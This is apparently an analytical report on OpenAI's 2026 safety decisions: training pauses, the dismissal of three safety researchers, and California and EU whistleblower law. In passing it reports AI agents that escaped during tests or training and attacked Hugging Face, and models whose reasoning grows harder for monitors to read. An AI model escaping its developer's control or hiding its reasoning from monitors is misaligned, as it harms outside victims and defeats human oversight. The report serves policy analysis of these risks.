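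Chen argued that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The events of 2026 support this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that reached the chatbot all escaped during tests or training, before any launch review could have caught them. Safety staff who work with the researchers running them are better placed to notice a weak environment and get it fixed. A separate team may learn of the problem late, or write a report that nobody acts on.

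The argument for a separate reporting line is that someone responsible for research progress should not also supervise the people who may need to delay it. Serious disagreements between safety and research staff then have to go to a more senior executive. If both groups report to Glaese, she can settle a dispute herself, and the chief executive may never hear about it. Splitting Preparedness by subject adds a smaller problem, because it is less clear who should speak up about a model that looks tolerable in each area but worrying overall.

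OpenAI's restraint in August and September shows that safety staff can still get a model held back under the new structure, but not that the structure helped, because the company had just been through a public disaster and its top executives were paying unusually close attention to safety. The older structure also failed, since the two employees gave their warnings about monitoring before Heidecke left. A month with no recent crisis, a tight launch date and ambiguous results would be a better test of the new structure.

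Gizmodo listed the many safety leaders who have left OpenAI since 2024 and found no direct evidence that Heidecke's departure was part of an effort to release products faster. But a safety leader who may soon be gone, or who holds the post temporarily, as Jain did in July, has less standing in an argument with a research chief.

### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI had at least five possible reasons for restraint, and more than one may be true.

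| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | OpenAI releases models that do well and holds back those that do badly | It released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within four weeks |
| Publicity about the July breach | Strong measures at first, weaker ones as attention fades | The second pause was wider than the first |
| Lawsuits and investigations | Measures that would look good in court, and few admissions | OpenAI paused, but also published admissions that California used against it |
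| The share offering | Either fewer risks or faster releases | Both versions fit |
| Competitors slowing down | OpenAI moves after its competitors or together with them | It announced its pause 13 days before Anthropic announced one |

The best evidence that test results led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is that it released the other Astra model, even though the share offering and the competition were much the same on 3 September as on 28 September. Outside pressure did rise in those weeks, with Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development and OpenAI's disclosure about government websites. Without the test scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed badly or narrowly missed a standard that OpenAI would have relaxed under less pressure.

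Tests alone don't explain the summer pause. Before July, executives answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule, but afterwards they accepted expensive monitoring and weeks of delay. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and Altman pointed to "various degrees of misalignment" in its most powerful models. Both statements may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but OpenAI wrote in a 1 September post that it paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

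The breach's effect on OpenAI's response is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered its part in it, so we can't know how OpenAI would have responded in private. The September pause is a slightly better test because, according to OpenAI, it began five days before the public heard of the incident. But OpenAI had promised that month to disclose such incidents, and its executives may have expected bad publicity.

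Legal and political pressure fits the timing less well. TechSpot noted that just over a week before OpenAI's August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, but the pause had probably already begun by then. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI that summer. Their subpoena covered advertising, user data and internal policies, and is not reported to have covered training. The White House opposed a slowdown, and Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

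The share offering doesn't predict much by itself, because it could explain almost any decision OpenAI made. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* counted it among OpenAI's reasons to move fast, and investors do want new products. But a second attack would frighten them, which also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful.

OpenAI does not seem to have waited for its main competitor. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. But Anthropic's several-week pause may already have been under way, so only the order of the announcements is certain. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which both companies endorsed within hours, may have reassured them that they would not be slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of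 the letter. In July, Altman had blamed the breach.

In late November OpenAI called for safety thresholds shared with its competitors, which suggests it still saw slowing down alone as a disadvantage. If the SAG made written recommendations in August or September, they could show whether the leadership was following its safety staff's advice or acting for its own reasons. California may be able to obtain them in its lawsuit.

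## The three safety researchers OpenAI fired and the law on whistleblowers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, the day its second training pause ended. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for pressing it on safety and working closely with outsiders. A court could settle only part of this dispute, because US whistleblower law protects employees who take certain kinds of warnings to certain recipients, which usually don't include outside research groups.

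### What the three had argued for

Since late 2024 OpenAI has offered reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called the chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or a monitoring program can read it. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and what it is about to do. If an agent writes that it will try a stolen password, a monitor has a chance to stop it first. OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

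A developer can lose this view of its models because a model may leave important steps out of its notes, or because a new design could let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Balesni described this as making AIs "much better at thinking inside their heads", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Such a design is tempting because the model could reason for longer while writing less. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that argued for keeping the reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

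In the summer of 2026 the chief scientist of Redwood Research drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also gave the Redwood scientist a copy with OpenAI's secrets removed. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with the scientist.

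On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also wrote that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and that he wanted to prevent a race into designs nobody could monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who help AI whistleblowers.

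OpenAI's research leaders and the three researchers agreed on the danger but differed on what OpenAI should do about it before its competitors agreed to anything. The researchers wanted every frontier company, including OpenAI, to stop making its models harder to monitor for as long as it relied on monitoring for safety, which would have limited the models OpenAI's leaders could build. The leaders have endorsed an industry-wide commitment but have not promised that OpenAI would give up a design on its own, so their position has the same weakness as other promises that depend on competitors.

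### The argument over METR's access

After the July attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. The scope of the investigation caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak said he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the investigators first had two days on site, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Glaese's worry was legitimate, because the records of a frontier model at work can reveal how its developer built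 it. But six days is very little time to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents did, and the results support Korbak's complaint.

OpenAI made Korbak its technical contact for METR, which contracted Redwood's chief scientist to help analyse the logs. The chief scientist, who had already publicly called for an investigation, was therefore discussing the attack with Korbak. He was also discussing the design of future models with Balesni. Korbak says he wrote to the chief scientist on both OpenAI's own chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An employer looking for a leak about model designs would take an interest in these conversations, even if all of them were proper.

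### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

Within weeks of the article about Astra, OpenAI told employees that it was looking for the source. In September its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Redwood's chief scientist as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. The scientist, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

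A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The table sets out the two accounts. OpenAI's account comes from its public statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, and its answers to reporters. The researchers' account comes from their posts, interviews and an open letter published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

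| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once. The inquiry found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter describes. | OpenAI gave its reasons only in conversation. It told Korbak that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. |
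| Did they leak? | It suspected them of passing design secrets to an outside researcher. It has not publicly called them the source of the article. | They were not the source and never shared confidential information. The article harmed their own work on an agreement between companies. |
| Was Signal a problem? | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason. | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. |
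| Did they break the rules on outside contact? | They went around established procedures, and the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. | They stayed within their jobs. Staff were writing the rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way. |
| What did Wang do? | Her access to an executive's email was not in itself the problem. | OpenAI said it fired her for accessing that email. She had asked the company to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. |
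| Did their views on safety matter? | No. The company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. | Yes. Balesni says it fired them for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. |

The two sides agree on more than the table suggests. Neither disputes that Korbak was METR's official contact, that the three argued openly for more caution, or that Wang once had permission to use the executive's inbox. They also broadly agree on what OpenAI should do next. They disagree about what information was shared, whether the rules allowed it, and what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

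Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI accused Wang of repeatedly opening the executive's email, whereas she describes one mistake in an inbox that her phone had merged with her own. She says she had asked for the access to be removed nearly a year earlier. Server logs could probably show how many messages she opened and when, so this should be the easiest of the disagreements to settle. The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. The three say nobody at the company put this allegation to them.

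OpenAI has not publicly identified a document, a date or a rule. It says it keeps individual employment matters private, which is a normal policy, and it may also be worried about a lawsuit. But its reference to a further breach of trust is hard to answer. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that the company did not say whether it had told the researchers what the breach was.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. While still employed there, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. If managers dismissed Korbak for his opinions, they did so some time after he voiced them. But the dismissals came just after the METR report had embarrassed the company and the Astra article had made monitorability a public issue, so managers may have become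 less willing to tolerate such opinions.

### The letters to OpenAI

The three sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise of outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and let safety staff speak openly with each other and with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules about such contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", but did not ask for their jobs back.

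OpenAI told NPR that it had sent staff a memo "strongly" agreeing with these recommendations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Agreeing committed the company to little, because the recommendations had no deadline or measure of success. Neither the committee nor the advisory group is known to have answered the letter or reviewed the dismissals.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. Casar had been writing to OpenAI since August, and on 2 September he complained that its first reply was "insufficient" because it did not release the logs he had asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). In the new letter, the lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared,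 with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. Constantin reports that they also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

By early December, no reply to the House letter had become public, and neither had any lawsuit or official complaint by the researchers. OpenAI may have answered privately. The researchers may still sue, since employees in California generally have three years to do so for retaliation, or their claims may be in private arbitration, which many companies' contracts require. The members who signed the letter could not compel an answer in October, but Democratic-led committees could subpoena one starting in January.

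### What SB 53 protects

California employers can normally fire people for any lawful reason or for none, so an unfair dismissal is illegal only if it violates a specific protection. SB 53 created one for staff at companies that develop frontier models. A claim under it must meet several requirements and fails if any is missing.

The first is the employee's job. SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which are mostly deaths, injuries or serious damage caused by a model. It doesn't cover contractors, or a product engineer who happens to notice something alarming.

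The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer has violated the rest of SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework or misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

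- by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee doesn't have to be right, but a general fear of AI is not enough.

SB 53 then limits who may receive the warning to four recipients: California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and non-profits are not on the list. It is unclear whether a single member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

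Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except those accused in a report, who don't see that one. Employees who report anonymously are harder to punish, though managers on a small team may guess who they are.

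If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the protected warning was a contributing factor in the dismissal, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief, which might include giving the job back, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to grant it. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

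### Other laws that might apply

The table compares California's general whistleblower statute with the European rules and a bill in the US Congress.

| | California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees in any industry | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
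| What the person must believe | The employer has broken a law or regulation | The information is true and shows a breach of EU law, including the AI Act | There is a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Who may receive the warning | A public agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer's internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
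| Remedies | Lost pay and other damages, getting the job back, and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Set by each member state | Getting the job back, double back pay and damages |

Section 1102.5 covers far more workers than SB 53 but requires a suspected breach of law, so a warning about a lawful but dangerous model doesn't qualify. Unlike SB 53, it expressly protects an employee whom the employer wrongly believes to have gone to the authorities, which could help someone caught up in a leak inquiry. But it doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone who has violated the confidentiality of trade secrets. OpenAI would surely rely on that exception, which the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 doesn't contain.

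The European directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is the most generous of these laws to employees on proof, because once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. It is also the only one that makes meaningful provision for disclosures to civil society groups. Its preamble lists them among the outlets for a public disclosure, which the law protects if the authorities failed to act in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. A private conversation with a non-profit may not count as a public disclosure. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so it would help OpenAI's staff in Dublin more than those in San Francisco.

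Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would extend whistleblower protection nationwide to warnings about dangers that break no law, including a warning taken to Casar. It would not cover a private conversation with METR. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

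### How a claim under SB 53 would go

If the three worked in California and sued under SB 53, Korbak and Balesni would probably pass the first test. Both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI could argue that she managed a programme and did not assess risks herself, but that objection seems weak.

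Korbak's obvious claim is that OpenAI fired him for talking to METR, which he says is the reason the company gave him. This claim would probably fail even if a judge believed his whole account, because SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered employee, and METR is none of these. A claim based on Balesni's conversations with Redwood's chief scientist would probably fail for the same reason. If the two researchers shared no secrets and followed the rules, OpenAI treated them badly, but SB 53 does not protect conversations with an outside non-profit.

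Korbak's lawyers could try to get around this by arguing that he was in effect reporting to the company's own investigator, since OpenAI itself had asked METR to investigate and had told him to help. That is a sensible argument about the law's purpose, but the wording calls for "another covered employee". METR's investigators were not employees of OpenAI, and giving an outsider a desk or a laptop wouldn't make them one.

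The researchers would do better to rely on what they said inside the company, and argue that the complaint about outside contact was a pretext. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive, and had posted the earlier one in a channel that included Pachocki. At least some of these people could have acted on a warning. It shouldn't matter that they already knew about the problem, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the listener already has the information. A court might well read SB 53 the same way.

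It is harder to say whether the law covers the content of those warnings. A proposal that the industry avoid certain future designs is closer to policy advice than to a report that OpenAI is creating a specific danger now. Korbak's objection about METR's access has a similar weakness, because a narrow audit is not itself a catastrophic risk. His other work may support a stronger claim. According to the letter, he was trying to find out why models like Astra had become harder to monitor. If he told his managers that OpenAI could no longer reliably see whether a model rated Critical for cyberattacks was escaping its control, that would come close to the statute's wording. No such message is public, so outsiders can't tell whether he has this claim.

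He or Balesni would then have to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. Either could point out that OpenAI gave no written reasons, fired three critics at once, and has not publicly blamed any of them for the leak that started the inquiry. OpenAI would answer that it tolerated their criticism for months and that its investigators also questioned other people.

If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason for firing them. Proof that they had passed on details of a model's design would very likely be enough, even if some managers were also glad to see them go. It would be much weaker to prove only that they had used an unapproved app, particularly if executives used it as well. The researchers can't produce the deleted messages to show that they were harmless, which could hurt their case. But the missing messages could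 also hurt OpenAI once the burden of proof has moved to the company, because it would then need to show what was wrong with them.

Wang seems to have a weaker case under SB 53 than the other two. If her account is right and OpenAI fired her over an IT department's mistake, that would be unfair but not retaliation for a protected warning. Telling an executive that she had opened their email is not a report about catastrophic risk. Her best-known act of dissent was signing the July letter on pacing. California separately forbids employers to punish staff for political activity, which courts have read to include supporting a cause. But by the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the same letter, so she would need evidence of why the company singled her out.

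Bonta was investigating OpenAI by September and had asked people with information about its agents to contact his office. If Korbak had told Bonta's investigators what he told METR, and had reasonably believed that it revealed a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 would have protected him. The law gives a researcher more protection for going to the state attorney general than for speaking to an expert the company has invited in.

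The phone checks raise a smaller legal question. California generally bars employers from demanding access to an employee's personal accounts, including text messages, but lets them ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI was investigating a leak, so it has a fair argument that this exception applies. Even then, it could use what it found only for that investigation.

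### Why OpenAI could have had good reason

OpenAI's secrets are valuable, and people try to steal them. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that it had charged one of the company's engineers with hiding an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. He had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge is unproven and unrelated to the three researchers. But five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it had long been lax about such risks, so its becoming stricter is understandable. In August a senior executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security.

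The law also gives a company reasons to enforce secrecy. Information counts as a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. If OpenAI let staff discuss model designs with outsiders in messages that delete themselves, a competitor accused of theft could argue that OpenAI had failed to do so. Fifteen states had also told the company to preserve its records of the July attack. Automatic deletion is hard to reconcile with that order, though it is not known whether the chats came before or after the order.

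Safety researchers shouldn't be immune from dismissal. They see some of the company's most sensitive material, and one who sold it to a competitor should be fired even if he or she had also raised safety concerns. Nor should every researcher who disagrees with management be able to decide alone what outsiders see. SB 53 lets a developer defend a firing by proving that it would have fired the person even if the person hadn't raised concerns, and a temporary order under the Act doesn't stop the company from disciplining someone for unrelated misconduct.

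All of this shows that OpenAI could have had a good reason for the firings, but not that it did. Koch and his co-authors object that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. That objection is a little too simple, since a promise to give evaluators access doesn't permit each employee to choose what to send and how. But if Korbak is right that staff were still working out the rules during the investigation, OpenAI punished him for guessing wrong. The company says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it must believe that the people it fired did something worse.

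### Written rules for contact with outside assessors

The researchers proposed that OpenAI write the rules down. Useful rules would list the outsiders staff may speak with, the apps they may use, the subjects that are off limits, and someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. They would also rule out punishing anyone for following them. Anthropic's agreement with METR already does some of this.

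Clear rules would help both sides in a dispute like this one. Korbak could have shown that he followed them, or OpenAI could have identified the rule he broke and met its burden of proof in court much more easily. Clear rules would not remove all the friction. Monitorability depends partly on a model's architecture, so a rule like Anthropic's, which puts architecture off limits, would also have limited what Balesni could discuss with outside experts.

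OpenAI published protocols for its first embedded assessors, including Apollo Research, when it announced them on 16 November. OpenAI chooses the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

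Under these terms, Apollo's assessors know what to do, and someone in Korbak's position would have been spared some of the guesswork. Requiring confirmation is also defensible, since an employee can be mistaken and publishing the error would be unfair to the company. All three fired researchers still objected that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. The rule on contact is the strongest support for their view. An employee who thinks managers are concealing a danger, and who is not on the approved list, can't have a real conversation with Apollo until Apollo has brought in the company.

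Legislators could reduce the problem by adding approved assessors to the people who may receive a protected warning under SB 53. They would have to define who qualifies, or a competitor's consultant could claim the title. They could also require assessors to keep trade secrets confidential. Until then, an employee with a serious warning is safer taking it to a lawyer or a government official. Federal law shields a person from liability for giving either of them a trade secret in confidence, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected crime or other breach of law. That protection does not cover giving a trade secret to a non-profit.
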